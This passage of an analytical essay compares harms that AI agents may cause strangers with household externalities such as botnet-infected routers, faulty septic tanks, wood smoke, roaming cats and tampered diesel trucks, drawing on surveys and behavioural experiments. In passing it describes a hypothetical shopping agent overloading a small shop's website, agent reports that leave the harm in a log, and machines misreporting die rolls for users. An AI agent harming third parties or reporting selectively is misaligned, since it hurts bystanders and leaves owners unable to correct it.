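Some people join proxy networks on purpose by installing apps that pay them for their spare bandwidth. They may not know what passes through their connection. Because they are paid, they are more like an AI agent's owner than a Mirai victim, and telling them about the harm might achieve less than telling a Mirai victim would.

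### How far this applies to AI agents

A hijacked camera and a shopping agent can both harm strangers while working as their owners expect, and in both cases the harm can end without anyone correcting it. The agent stops requesting the small shop's page once it has bought the coffee grinder. A researcher who checked the shop's traffic a week later would find the problem gone and might credit the owner with fixing it, though the owner never knew about it and may use the same settings next time.

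An owner who removes Mirai gives up little more than some time and perhaps the use of a camera, because Mirai serves an attacker. An AI agent serves its owner, so stopping the harm it does can mean giving up a benefit. This difference matters less when the harm is unwanted, as in the version of the grinder story where the rapid requests were a fault. But the woman whose agent got the ninety-second price would have to give up a $16 saving to protect the shop. Nearly everyone who read a notice about Mirai did something about it, but she would probably be less likely to act.

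Other differences make tracing and repair easier for an agent's owner. She usually knows which agent she sent, while the man with 22 devices had to guess which one was infected. An agent is also easier to question and correct than a camera. These differences would help more if trouble with tracing and repair were the main reason that harm continued. In these studies, though, most people who knew about an infection got rid of it somehow, even when they misunderstood it, and the owners of long-lasting infections mostly needed somebody to tell them.

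An AI company could get an owner's attention by suspending her agent, much as the internet provider did by cutting off its customers' internet. Those customers wanted to get back online and had no use for the malware, but the agent's owner might want it back with the same settings, because those settings got her the grinder for $164.

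## Do consumers pay for security that mainly protects others?

Mirai gets into devices by trying standard passwords, so an owner who sets a new password on the first day can usually keep it out. Prevention tests an owner's concern for strangers more than cleanup does, because nobody sends the owner a notice or cuts off their internet. The owner has to spend time or money to prevent a harm that may never happen and would mostly affect someone else.

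### How many owners take precautions

ISPreview's *Survey Claims Half of UK Broadband Users Leave Routers Open to Cyberattack* (2025) describes a survey of 3,242 UK internet users for Broadband Genie, a price-comparison site, with help from the security software company McAfee. Of those surveyed, 47% had never changed any of their router's default settings. Asked for the main reason, 73% said they did not understand why they would need to, and 22% said they did not know how.

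The table compares these results with two earlier rounds, reported in ISPreview's *Survey Warns Many UK Broadband Routers Open to Security Threats* (2018) and *Survey Claims UK Internet Users Leave Broadband Routers Open to Hackers* (2024). Some of the newer figures come from Stahie's *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?* (2025). The administrator password controls the router's settings and is separate from the Wi-Fi password.

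| | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 2,205 | 3,045 | 3,242 |
| Never changed the administrator password | 82% | 86% | 81% |
| Never updated the router's software | 86% | 89% | 84% |

The figures have barely moved in seven years, but the reasons people give have changed. In 2018, 48% did not know why they would change the settings and 34% did not know how. If the question stayed the same, more of the neglect is now due to people seeing no need for a change, and less to people not knowing how to make one.

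The danger is smaller than these numbers suggest. As ISPreview points out, internet providers supply most home routers, usually with a randomly generated password, and an owner may be right to leave a strong one alone. Someone whose router updates itself could also truthfully say she has never updated it. The survey shows that owners do little, but it doesn't measure how many routers a criminal could get into.

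Americans describe themselves as more careful. In a May 2024 survey of about 2,000 people by Consumer Reports (2024), 57% said they changed default passwords on devices such as routers and smart appliances, and 68% said they installed software updates as soon as they were available. The countries may differ, but the surveys also asked different questions. Consumer Reports asked about good habits in general, and many people were probably thinking of their phones when they answered about updates.

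Some owners also keep devices after the updates have stopped. *Millions of people in the UK at risk of using unsecure routers* (Which?, 2021) estimated that up to 2.4 million UK adults had not had a new router in five years. In *Router Security*, the security expert Bruce Schneier explains that the team that designs a router often breaks up once the product is finished, leaving nobody to write updates. The owner then has to buy a new router to get updates, even though the old one still works.

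### Why the neglect can be reasonable

Economists would not expect owners to do much better. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, compare insecure machines to air pollution and traffic congestion, because people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full cost. In 2000, a typical virus used infected computers to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. Anderson and Moore cite the economist Hal Varian's point from that year that a rational consumer might well spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping her own hard disk but might not spend it to stop an attack on someone else.

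Even a buyer who cares about security may not get it. Anderson and Moore borrow an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers can tell them apart. Buyers might offer the average of $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to about $1,000. People buying software or cameras can't tell which products are secure either, so companies have little reason to pay for security.

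A trustworthy label would help if buyers can't recognise a secure product, but if they don't care about strangers, a label that promised to protect strangers would change very little.

Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people are often right to ignore security advice, even when it is meant to protect them. The "externalities" in his title are mainly the time and effort users lose because of attacks, rather than harm to third parties.

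One of Herley's examples is phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. Experts tell people to check web addresses for signs of a fake, and he assumes this takes a minute a day. He counts 180 million American adults online and values their time at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. The advice would then cost $15.9 billion a year. Phishing caused direct losses of about $60 million a year, or 33 cents per online adult, and banks seemed to cover nearly all of that.

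The advice compares just as badly when measured in time. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year. If each victim spent ten hours sorting it out, that averaged 2.2 minutes per user per year. Inspecting addresses would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long.

Herley's argument has limits. The $60 million is what criminals stole while many people were already taking some care, so it does not show how much they would steal if everyone stopped. Most device security also takes much less time than a minute a day. Changing a router's password takes perhaps ten minutes, once, or about $2.40 of the owner's time at his rate.

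By his reasoning, owners will do even less when the loss falls on strangers. The owner gains almost nothing, so nearly any effort is too much. But the effort may still be worthwhile overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals hijack one in fifty routers with standard passwords, and that each hijacked router does $200 of damage to other people. Changing the password then prevents $4 of expected harm for $2.40 of effort. An owner who counts seven cents of every dollar that others lose, as in the grinder example, would value that at only 28 cents.

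Anderson and Moore's argument leads to much the same prediction, but they describe an exception. SSH and IPsec, two methods of securing connections between computers, spread because each firm that adopted them benefited within its own network, whatever other firms did. Similarly, the security that owners of AI agents buy for themselves might also protect strangers.

### What people say they would pay

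Rowe and Wood (2013), in *Are Home Internet Users Willing to Pay ISPs for Improvements in Cyber Security?*, made a separate estimate of how much users would pay to protect other people. In late 2010 they surveyed 3,635 American broadband users. Each person chose seven times between two hypothetical security packages, and after each choice said whether they would support their internet provider adopting the one they preferred.

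The packages differed in their monthly fee, the time they required and the provider's power to cut off infected customers. They also differed in how much they reduced the risk of crashes, of identity theft, and of harm to others from the customer's own poor security. In one sample question, the second package differed from the first only in that it cost $3 more a month and greatly reduced the risk to others. Rowe and Wood used thousands of such choices to estimate what each feature was worth to the average person.

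| Feature | Average value per month |
|---|---|
| Greatly reducing the risk of identity theft | $6.51 |
| Greatly reducing the risk of the computer slowing down or crashing | $4.40 |
| Never being cut off by the provider | $4.32 |
| Greatly reducing the risk to others | $2.94 |
| Avoiding an hour of security tasks | $0.73 |

Survey respondents valued protecting others nearly half as much as protecting themselves from identity theft. This is some evidence that people care at least a little about strangers, at least when a survey makes the choice explicit.

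The result does not show how much weight they gave to a stranger's dollar (α), because nobody told them how much harm their computers might do. At $2.94 a month, they would pay about $35 a year. Someone willing to pay that much would be giving other people's losses half the weight of her own if she thought her poor security cost them $70 a year, but a twentieth of the weight if she thought it cost them $700.

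Rowe and Wood also priced a package that helped other people without reducing the customer's own risks. It took an hour a month and let the provider cut off infected customers, much like the walled garden that worked well against Mirai. They valued it at $1.22 a month and concluded that the average user would pay for it.

That conclusion is too generous. Their formula measures the value of having the option to take the package, so the result is positive even for a package that most people would refuse. The preferences they estimated imply that only about one in six people would choose this package over nothing, even if it were free. Much of this reluctance comes from the threat of being cut off, which bothered people more than the risk to others did.

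The last row of the table is also hard to believe. It implies that people would do an hour of security tasks for 73 cents, a twentieth of what Herley thought their time was worth. If they minded so little, they would readily follow security advice. Yet one provider told Rowe and Wood that only half its customers had downloaded a security package that came free with their subscription.

People usually say they would pay more than they actually pay. Rowe and Wood cite field experiments to support their method, and choosing between packages is probably more realistic than naming a price. But they told survey respondents how well each package worked, which real customers seldom know.

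In a later experiment, British researchers asked 971 adults how much extra they would pay for better security in one of five household devices. The researchers gave a typical price for the device and described a 50% or 90% improvement in security. On average, people said they would pay about £25 extra for a £40 router, £64 extra for a £160 security camera and £70 extra for a £500 television.

The size of the improvement made no clear difference to these amounts. That suggests many people were expressing general approval of security, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. People who had just ranked security features for a possible product label offered more, mainly for cameras. Reminding shoppers about security might therefore make them willing to pay slightly more.

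These are large sums, but they don't show that anyone would pay to stop a camera from attacking strangers. The question measured security only by the number of incidents "you experience each year", such as losing personal data or getting a virus on the device.

Simpler polls are even harder to interpret. The Internet Society's *If We Care About the Internet*, which urges people to help prevent botnets, cites a survey in which 52% of users were willing to pay more for better product security. Some may have wanted to protect strangers, but they also had their own reasons to want a secure product.

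### Moving the duty to makers

Lawmakers have started to make manufacturers responsible for security instead. Since April 2024, UK rules have banned the sale of connected products with universal or easily guessed passwords. Manufacturers must also provide a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will supply updates.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. Since September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 2027, they must sell products with secure default settings and, in most cases, provide security updates for at least five years.

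A ban on weak passwords avoids the problem Herley identified. If a million owners each spent ten minutes changing a password, their time would be worth about $2.4 million. A manufacturer can give each router its own password at the factory, presumably for much less, and owners don't need to know the reason for it.

The UK requires makers to state how long they will provide security updates, which helps a buyer who wants a secure camera but can't recognise one. This helps less if she buys the cheapest camera anyway because the risk falls on other people. The EU's minimum support period will protect those people whether or not she thinks about them.

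The EU's main requirements have not yet taken effect, so nobody can measure their results. The UK rules are hard to judge from surveys of owners. The 2024 Broadband Genie survey ended three days before the rules began. A year later, the share of people who had never changed their administrator password was five percentage points lower. But the ban could succeed without changing that share, because an owner whose device comes with a unique password has little reason to replace it.

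Compliance is also uncertain. Universal passwords had become uncommon well before the ban, according to ISPreview, but router makers still use widely known logins, according to Insurance Business' *Brokers urged to address router security gaps in UK homes*. The ban doesn't affect devices already in people's homes, and it would not stop a TV box that arrives with malware installed, as some in the BADBOX 2.0 botnet did. A better test would compare how often botnets capture devices sold before and after the rules began.

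AI companies could take advantage of the same inertia. If a shopping agent came with a limit of one request an hour to each website, many owners would probably never change it, just as nearly half of those surveyed had never changed a router setting. But owners who gain from rapid requests would have a reason to remove the limit, and a rival company could attract them by selling an agent without one.

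## Do households notice the pollution and damage they cause?

Heating a room with wood, driving an old car and letting a cat roam can all harm neighbours or wildlife. Owners get something out of these activities, whereas they gain little from keeping a weak router password. Researchers have both measured the harm and asked owners about it, so owners' answers can be compared with the measurements.

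Owners may leave such harm uncorrected because they do not see it, because they see evidence of it but do not believe that it matters or that they caused it, or because they know about it and do not mind enough to stop. In the chain from harm to correction, not seeing the harm corresponds to a low s or n, and not minding it corresponds to a low c. Not believing the evidence is often a failure to trace the harm (a), but an owner can accept that the smoke is hers and still think it harmless.

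### Not seeing

About 526,000 Irish households treat their own waste water, mostly with septic tanks. A septic tank is a buried chamber where solids settle before the liquid drains into the ground. A faulty tank can pollute streams and put dangerous bacteria into drinking wells. Its owner may not notice, because the toilet can flush normally while the tank leaks into a ditch.

Fox-Rogers, Hynds and colleagues (2026), in *Remediation of Faulty Septic Tanks*, asked owners who had never had an official inspection whether their septic system would pass one. Of the 647 who answered, 80% thought it would. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency reports in *Domestic Waste Water Treatment System Inspections 2025* that inspectors failed 59% of the 1,466 systems they visited that year.

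Those two figures probably exaggerate how wrong owners are. Inspectors concentrate on areas where septic tanks pose a known pollution risk, whereas the survey spread through councils, rural groups and farming news outlets and may have attracted careful owners. Of another 89 respondents who remembered the result of a past inspection, 88% said they had passed. So 80% may have been a realistic guess for the kind of person who answers a survey about septic tanks. It would be too high in the areas that inspectors visit, where about half of all inspected systems have failed since 2013.

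Curtis (2024), in *Drinking water and domestic wastewater treatment*, surveyed 1,897 owners of registered septic tanks and similar systems in five counties and Galway city. Only about 10% of households had noticed symptoms of a fault in the past five years. Almost one in five systems had not been emptied of sludge in that time, mainly because the owners thought it unnecessary. Official inspectors visit so few systems that, at the 2025 rate, they would take about 360 years to visit every one once.

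Owners can miss this danger even when it threatens them. About 176,000 Irish households have both a septic tank and a private well, so a leak could contaminate their own drinking water. But only one in five of the well owners in Curtis's survey had tested their water in the past three years. The most common reason for not testing was that they saw no problem with the water.

Drivers may also not notice how much they pollute. A car with a worn-out catalytic converter, the part that cleans the exhaust, may drive normally, and its driver leaves the fumes behind. Researchers can measure the fumes by remote sensing, in which they shine infrared and ultraviolet light across a road and detect how much of it the exhaust absorbs at the wavelengths particular to each pollutant. Comparing the pollutants with the carbon dioxide in the same exhaust shows how much the car emits for the fuel it burns, while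 a camera records the number plate. Such surveys have found that a small share of vehicles emits much of the pollution, so most drivers who assume their car is fairly clean are right, but the minority who are wrong do much of the damage.

An official test doesn't always reveal that a household's car pollutes too much. California requires most petrol cars more than eight years old to pass a Smog Check every two years. Highway patrol officers also pull over cars at random for a voluntary roadside test. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026) found that 14% of cars that had passed their Smog Check at the first attempt within the past year failed at the roadside. The drivers of those cars had good reason to think they were clean, because they had recently passed.

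Some of those cars had presumably developed faults since the official test. In others, the garage may have cheated, for example by plugging the testing equipment into a clean car. The roadside test is voluntary and doesn't affect a car's official status, but drivers who suspected a problem may still have refused it, which would make the true failure rate higher.

### Seeing without believing

Many people who produce wood smoke think of pollution as something others cause, even though the smoke seems harder to miss than a leaking tank. Home wood burning in Canada emits as much fine particulate matter as transport and industry combined, according to *Residential wood smoke*, a review by the Canadian public health centre NCCEH. These particles are small enough to travel deep into the lungs, and long exposure raises the risk of heart and lung disease. In a study for NSW EPA, the environmental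 regulator in New South Wales, Australia, wood-heater owners in the Upper Hunter region tended to see mines, power stations and diesel traffic as the only real polluters.

*Reducing Domestic Wood Burning through Voluntary Air Quality Alerts* (Heydon, Price and colleagues, 2026) reports similar views from Swansea, a Welsh city where the researchers texted or emailed stove users whenever pollution rose near their homes. Some participants doubted that one stove mattered next to a steelworks or a busy road. Others were reassured by the official approval labels on their stoves. One asked why they should stop if they were burning more cleanly than 98% of people with a wood burner. Even a stove that meets the latest European design standard emits over 300 times as much fine particulate matter as a gas boiler. A safety label on an AI agent might reassure its owner in the same way, regardless of how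 strict the standard was.

Several participants trusted their own senses more than the sensors. One of the most cooperative participants described the attitude as "can't see it, can't smell it" and wondered whether a monitor was really nearby.

Wood smoke affects the household too, so this disbelief is not just a way of dismissing harm to strangers. *Children's Particulate Matter Exposure Characterization* (2021), a study in New Hampshire, found that children whose families used a wood stove had about 17% higher personal exposure to fine particles. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 3% to 34%.

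Measurements inside the home can also fail to persuade people. For *COmmunities Facilitating incREasing Smoke-free Homes (CO-FRESH)* (2025), researchers put air monitors in 22 homes in Indonesia and Malaysia where an adult smoked indoors. Many residents blamed the high readings on things like neighbourhood rubbish fires. They may have been partly right, since the monitors measured the particles in the air but not their source.

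A roaming cat is more like an AI agent than a stove is, because it acts on its own and mostly out of its owner's sight. *Reconciling actual and perceived rates of predation by domestic cats* (McDonald, Maclean and colleagues, 2015) studied 86 cats in two British villages. Owners estimated how much prey their cats brought home, then recorded it for four months in Cornwall and up to fourteen in Scotland. Most owners correctly judged whether their cat would bring back any prey. Among the cats that did, the owner's estimate had no clear relationship to the number of animals recorded. Owners in the Cornish village recorded between zero and about ten animals a month per cat. With only about thirty hunting cats in each village, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, but it found no evidence that owners could judge the amount of prey well.

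Lockwood, Bulling and Huck (2025), in *What the Cat Dragged in*, followed 553 British cats for up to 43 months, but they could count only the prey that owners found. If a cat ate a mouse in a hedge, its owner had nothing to record. An AI agent's reports may be just as selective, as in the coffee-grinder example.

Checking for too short a time can also mislead owners. *Spatio-Temporal Variation in Predation by Urban Domestic Cats* (Thomas, Fellowes and Baker, 2012) found that about 65% of owners in Reading, a town in southern England, received no prey from their cats in a given season, but only 22% had received none after eight seasons. Like a cat owner who sees no prey for one winter, an owner who finds nothing wrong in one week of her agent's log could wrongly conclude that it does no harm.

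After the Cornish owners had finished recording, McDonald and colleagues asked 45 of them for their opinions. Sixty per cent disagreed that domestic cats are harmful to wildlife, and 98% would not have been happy to keep their cat on their property at all times. Owners whose cats had brought home more prey were no more likely to see a problem or accept restrictions. The owners had just spent four months recording their cats' prey, so they can't have lacked evidence. But the researchers hadn't asked them the same questions beforehand, so keeping the record may have changed some owners' minds.

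Some of these owners may have been right about wildlife. *Outdoor domestic cats and wildlife* (2022) argues that people have read too much into studies of hunting cats. One study estimated that cats caused 30% of sparrow deaths in an English village, but it also reported that the village had many more sparrows than average. Cats can kill many birds without reducing the population, so an owner could accept everything in her own records and still reasonably disagree that cats harm wildlife in that sense. Other owners apparently accepted that cats kill and saw nothing wrong with it; one wrote "but it's nature" on the questionnaire.

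### Knowing without minding

Some owners of diesel pickup trucks have paid for changes that make their trucks pollute more. The US Environmental Protection Agency examined sales records from 26 companies involved in selling equipment and software that defeat emission controls. In *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), it estimated that people had removed the controls from more than 550,000 trucks in about a decade, or roughly 15% of the diesel trucks originally certified with those controls.

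The extra nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, equal the emissions of more than 9 million untampered trucks. By that estimate, each tampered truck emits about as much nitrogen oxide as 17 untampered ones. If all the other trucks were untampered, the tampered 15% would emit around three quarters of the total. The estimate covers only the companies the agency investigated, so the real number of tampered trucks may be higher.

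Owners removed the emissions controls from their trucks to save money and time on maintenance, to get more power or better fuel economy, or to customise them. They must have known that the controls were gone, but they may not have known that removing them can multiply some pollutants by tens or hundreds. The software also stops the "check engine" light from coming on, so owners get no reminder on the dashboard. An AI agent's owner can silence warnings too, as MJ Rathbun's owner did by telling the agent to deal with comments itself and not ask.

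The threat of punishment has weakened. In 2020 an individual could face a civil penalty of up to $4,819 for tampering with emissions controls, though federal enforcement concentrated on manufacturers and suppliers. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) reports that President Trump has since pardoned nine people with convictions related to tampering. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) reports that the administration has also cut back enforcement more widely. Public health advocates were alarmed, while people in the industry said truckers and parts makers had needed clearer and more workable rules.

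Other diesel owners polluted without knowing it. Volkswagen programmed cars to run cleanly during official tests and pollute far more on the road. Cummins, an engine maker, installed illegal devices on more than 600,000 Ram pickups, according to the EPA. A recall for this kind of cheating is a good test of whether owners care about other people's air, because the repair reduces pollution without making the vehicle better to drive.

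The American settlements did not depend on owners' consciences. Cummins must get at least 85% of the trucks repaired within three years or pay further penalties, so it has a strong reason to make the repair convenient. Volkswagen offered to buy cars back, or to pay owners who kept them and accepted an approved repair, so drivers who responded may have just wanted the money.

Private garages carry out California's Smog Checks, so even drivers who would never tamper with a car can choose who inspects it. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. A garage's failure rate among all its customers also affected how much business it got. An earlier paper, *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998), found that customers could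 generally give inspectors an incentive to help them pass.

Some of these drivers may have been avoiding a mechanic they thought was dishonest rather than choosing to pollute, since a garage that also does repairs can make money by failing a clean car. But drivers who return to whichever garage passed them also reward garages that pass dirty cars, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage a driver uses. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, argue from evidence in Chile that competition pushes inspectors to misreport, especially when the harm falls on people other than the customer. They conclude that each market should have a single inspection company.

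The roadside tests in California suggest that lax inspections let polluting cars pass. Cars failed more often if their certificates came from garages that had low scores or had lost their licences than if they came from better garages. A failed Smog Check did not guarantee a lasting repair. Of 125 cars that had first failed and later obtained a certificate, 65% failed at the roadside within a year. The figure in the previous two years was 30% of 345 cars, so neither is precise, but both are well above the 14% for cars that passed the first time.

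Knowing about a danger in general may not be enough to make people act. In Curtis's survey, seven in ten respondents knew that a faulty septic tank could harm the environment, but households with that knowledge were no more likely than others to have had their tank emptied. Fox-Rogers and colleagues cite an earlier study of 28 Irish households, most of which agreed that poorly maintained tanks were a threat. None had a maintenance routine, and they worried more about an inspection than about the effects of a fault.

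Some of these people may have minded polluting, since someone can know that faulty tanks pollute rivers and sincerely believe that her own is fine. The truck owners are clearer examples of people who did not mind, because each knew what had happened to their own vehicle.

### When feedback worked

Despite their doubts, 41 of the 49 stove users in Swansea said they skipped at least one fire after an alert during the four weeks. Those 41 reported avoiding 606 hours of burning between them, which Heydon and colleagues calculate as a reduction of about 38%. Averaged over all 49 participants, the reduction was a little under a third.

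| How often they followed the alerts | Households | Hours of burning avoided | Hours per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always or often | 24 | 364 | 15 |
| Sometimes | 11 | 222 | 20 |
| Rarely or never | 14 | 21 | 1.5 |

People who only sometimes followed the alerts avoided more burning per person than those who followed them most consistently, perhaps because they had burned more to begin with.

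All of these figures are based on participants' own estimates, and the trial had no control group. The participants were also unusual because they had chosen to sign up. Heydon and colleagues delivered letters and leaflets to more than 3,000 households, but so few people responded that the researchers dropped their planned comparison between areas and recruited through social media and email lists instead. Even if the alerts work well for people who sign up, they may have no effect on other households.

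Some participants cared about others. Ten of the 24 who followed the alerts most closely mentioned health as a reason, and one said the alerts had made them think about children in the street with breathing problems. People who could afford to turn on the central heating could act on that concern more easily. Participants who rarely followed the alerts were more likely to say they needed the stove to save money, although many participants got their wood cheaply or free. More people chose the look of a fire as their main reason for burning than chose saving money or heating the home.

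The alerts also came too late for nine people, who said they had already lit the stove by six in the evening. Most participants received between 15 and 25 alerts in 30 days, and some stopped paying attention because the advice was nearly always the same. An AI agent could warn its owner before it starts reloading a small shop's website, while she can still easily change the plan. If it sent a similar warning every evening, she would probably learn to ignore it, much as the testers approved nearly every command late in a session.

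Immediate feedback can also help people work out what is polluting their home. In a pilot for *Promoting Smoke-Free Homes* (2013), a monitor in a family's home gave light and sound signals when particle levels rose. The wife noticed that the signals came when her husband was at home, and said they had made the couple aware that his smoking led to harmful levels. *Effect of Using an Indoor Air Quality Sensor on Perceptions* (2018) reports that people who borrowed an air sensor from a library in Pittsburgh rated their knowledge of indoor pollution slightly higher afterwards. One had learned that vacuuming and cooking could cause it.

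Both studies were small and mainly concerned the air the household itself breathed. But they suggest why a signal tied to one action may convince people who would dispute a chart of the past week or a reading from elsewhere in their postcode. Someone who sees the pollution reading rise as she starts frying can less easily blame the neighbours. An agent's owner would need a similar link, such as a notice that a shop's web pages began to fail two minutes after her agent sped up its requests.

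Official notices have also led to many repairs in Ireland, where councils tell owners to fix septic tanks that fail inspection. By the end of 2025, owners had fixed 84% of the 7,212 systems that had failed since 2013, up from 70% at the end of 2018. A notice is about the owner's own tank, so she can no longer assume that the problem is somebody else's. But it can also lead to prosecution, and a grant of up to €12,000 may help pay for the work, so we can't tell how many owners would have made the repair just to protect their neighbours.

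Inspections may also improve routine care. In the survey by Fox-Rogers and colleagues, among owners who had emptied their tanks, 92% of those inspected did so as often as recommended, compared with 80% of those not inspected. The comparison includes only about 60 inspected owners, who may have differed from the uninspected owners in other ways.

The remaining faults can last for years. At the end of 2025, 442 notices had been open for more than two years, down from 523 a year earlier. Ireland's EPA credits the improvement to larger grants, tougher enforcement by some councils and its own closer oversight. Repair rates vary widely by area. Owners in County Carlow had fixed all 53 failed systems, while those in the city of Cork had fixed only 5 of 17. Inspectors told Fox-Rogers and colleagues that councils were short of staff and reluctant to go to court. They also described owners, such as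 a widow whose husband had always looked after the tank, who had understandable reasons for delay.

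## When owners know about the harm, do they act?

Someone who removes the emission controls from a truck knows they are gone. With most owners, it is hard to tell whether they didn't notice the harm or knew about it and didn't care. In a laboratory, researchers can control what each person knows.

### The unpressed button

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had people choose between receiving $6 while an anonymous stranger received $1, or both receiving $5. The second option cost the chooser a dollar and gave the stranger four more, and 74% chose it.

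Another group knew that A would pay them $6 and B $5, but not what the stranger would get. There were two equally likely possibilities:

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the stranger |
| B | $5 for each | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger |

They could click a button to find out, for free, which table applied. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44% did not click, and 86% of those people took the $6. Of the people who clicked and found a conflict, only 25% took the $6. Overall, when interests did conflict, the share choosing the even split fell from 74% to 37%.

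This fits poorly with the formula for when a check is worth making. Anyone who gives up a dollar so that a stranger can have four more is acting as if the stranger's dollar were worth at least 25 cents to her (α of 0.25 or more). About three quarters of people did that when they knew the payoffs. The formula implies that such a person should always click, because clicking is free and half the time it will show her that she can make this trade. So either knowing has a downside that the formula leaves out, or many people were not weighing the decision to click at all.

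Dana and colleagues favour the first explanation. They conclude that many people were fair in the original version mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann mentions a kinder possibility, that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know somebody will otherwise lose. An owner who thinks this way could feel blameless until somebody tells her what her agent did.

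Some people might have avoided clicking because it takes a little effort and delays the payment. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two paper folders, so that looking and not looking took the same effort, and made the choices anonymous even to the experimenters. When people knew the payoffs, 78% chose the even split, compared with 22% when they could avoid knowing. Only 27 people made the choice, but the drop was as large as in the original experiment.

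*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) later pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. About 40% of participants avoided learning the consequences of their choices. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Vu reports that 55% chose generously when they were told the consequences, compared with 39% when they had to choose whether to find out. Those who chose to find out were 7 percentage points more likely to choose generously than those who were told.

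These averages suggest that nearly half of the people who did not look would have chosen generously if someone had told them about the harm. Out of 100 people, 60 look, and about 37 of them choose generously. If all 100 had been told, 55 would have, and the extra 18 must come from the 40 who did not look. This estimate is rough and could be well off, because the averages come from different sets of experiments and because looking may itself make people more generous. But it suggests that owners could correct harm a good deal more often if their agents told them about it unasked than if the agents left the same facts in a log.

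### Reasons for not looking

The term "wilful ignorance" implies a motive, but people may fail to click for more ordinary reasons. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2021) tested this by changing who got the money. In the control condition, the chooser's payment went to a second stranger, so she had nothing to gain from A and no selfish choice to excuse. If people avoid information only to protect their image, everyone in this condition should have looked.

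In three online studies, 65% to 72% of people avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and 52% to 55% did so when it was not. Exley and Kessler calculate that concern for one's image explains at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance, depending on the study. They suggest that the other reasons include inattention, laziness and confusion.

In another version, the chooser got 50 cents whatever she did, so looking at the stranger's payoffs could only help the stranger. In one study, 47% still did not look. When people had to say first whether they wanted to see the payoffs, that share fell to 25%.

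Small changes like this one affect the results throughout these experiments. Grossman and Hua's *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (2025) reviewed 14 studies, in which the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%. The share was lower when information was cheaper and higher when people were in a hurry. In one of the studies, it fell sharply when people had to actively choose whether to see the information, and fell further when they would see it unless they declined. Some experiments, including one in Norway, found no clear sign of wilful ignorance.

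So a good part of the 40% average reflects whether people notice (n) rather than whether they are willing to act (c), and the average isn't fixed by human nature. That is encouraging for AI agents, since a company can change what its agent shows by default more easily than it can change its customers' consciences. The owner of the grinder-hunting agent would have to open a log to learn about the small shop, so by default she won't know. The agent could instead show the number of page requests next to the price. Making her answer a question about it after every purchase would probably work less well, since participants in these experiments faced the question only once.

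### Hiring someone less scrupulous

The owner of an AI agent leaves the choice between A and B to the agent. Other experiments have studied what happens when people hand such choices to someone else.

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, had participants repeatedly either decide how much money to share with a recipient or hire another participant to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when hired agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. A participant could keep almost all the money without personally refusing to share it, by continuing to hire an agent who shared little.

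Delegating also protects people from blame. In Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), one participant could choose a fair split, choose an unfair one, or leave the choice to a delegate who would also profit from the unfair split. The people who stood to lose could then pay to punish the participant or the delegate. When the delegate made the unfair choice, much of the punishment shifted to the delegate, and the chance to avoid blame was a strong motive for delegating.

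Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that people could shift blame by delegating even when the delegate had only unfair options to choose from. People who acted selfishly through such a delegate were punished less and ended up with more money than those who did so directly. However, the delegate received no extra blame when they could only trigger a random draw between the two outcomes.

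If blame shifts to AI agents in the same way, less of the harm will come back to the owner (low ρ). But the delegates in these experiments were people. A shopkeeper cannot punish software, so she might be angrier with its owner. Oexl's random draw hints that people blame an intermediary only when it appears to have made a choice. An AI agent, unlike a simple script, may appear to make one.

### Cheating without asking for it

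*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human delegate with a machine. It used a standard test of honesty in which participants see ten die rolls, report each one, and are paid one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four methods:

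| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | About 95% |
| The participant told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| The participant picked one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Participants who cheated by writing rules had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a 6 whenever the die showed a 1. Those who used the dial only had to move it towards profit, and the machine worked out which rolls to misreport. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating feel less wrong, because people can get the dishonest result without stating it. They had not expected the drop in honesty from 95% to 75% among people who had to write explicit rules. Delegating to a machine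 seems to have made some difference even when people had to spell out the lie.

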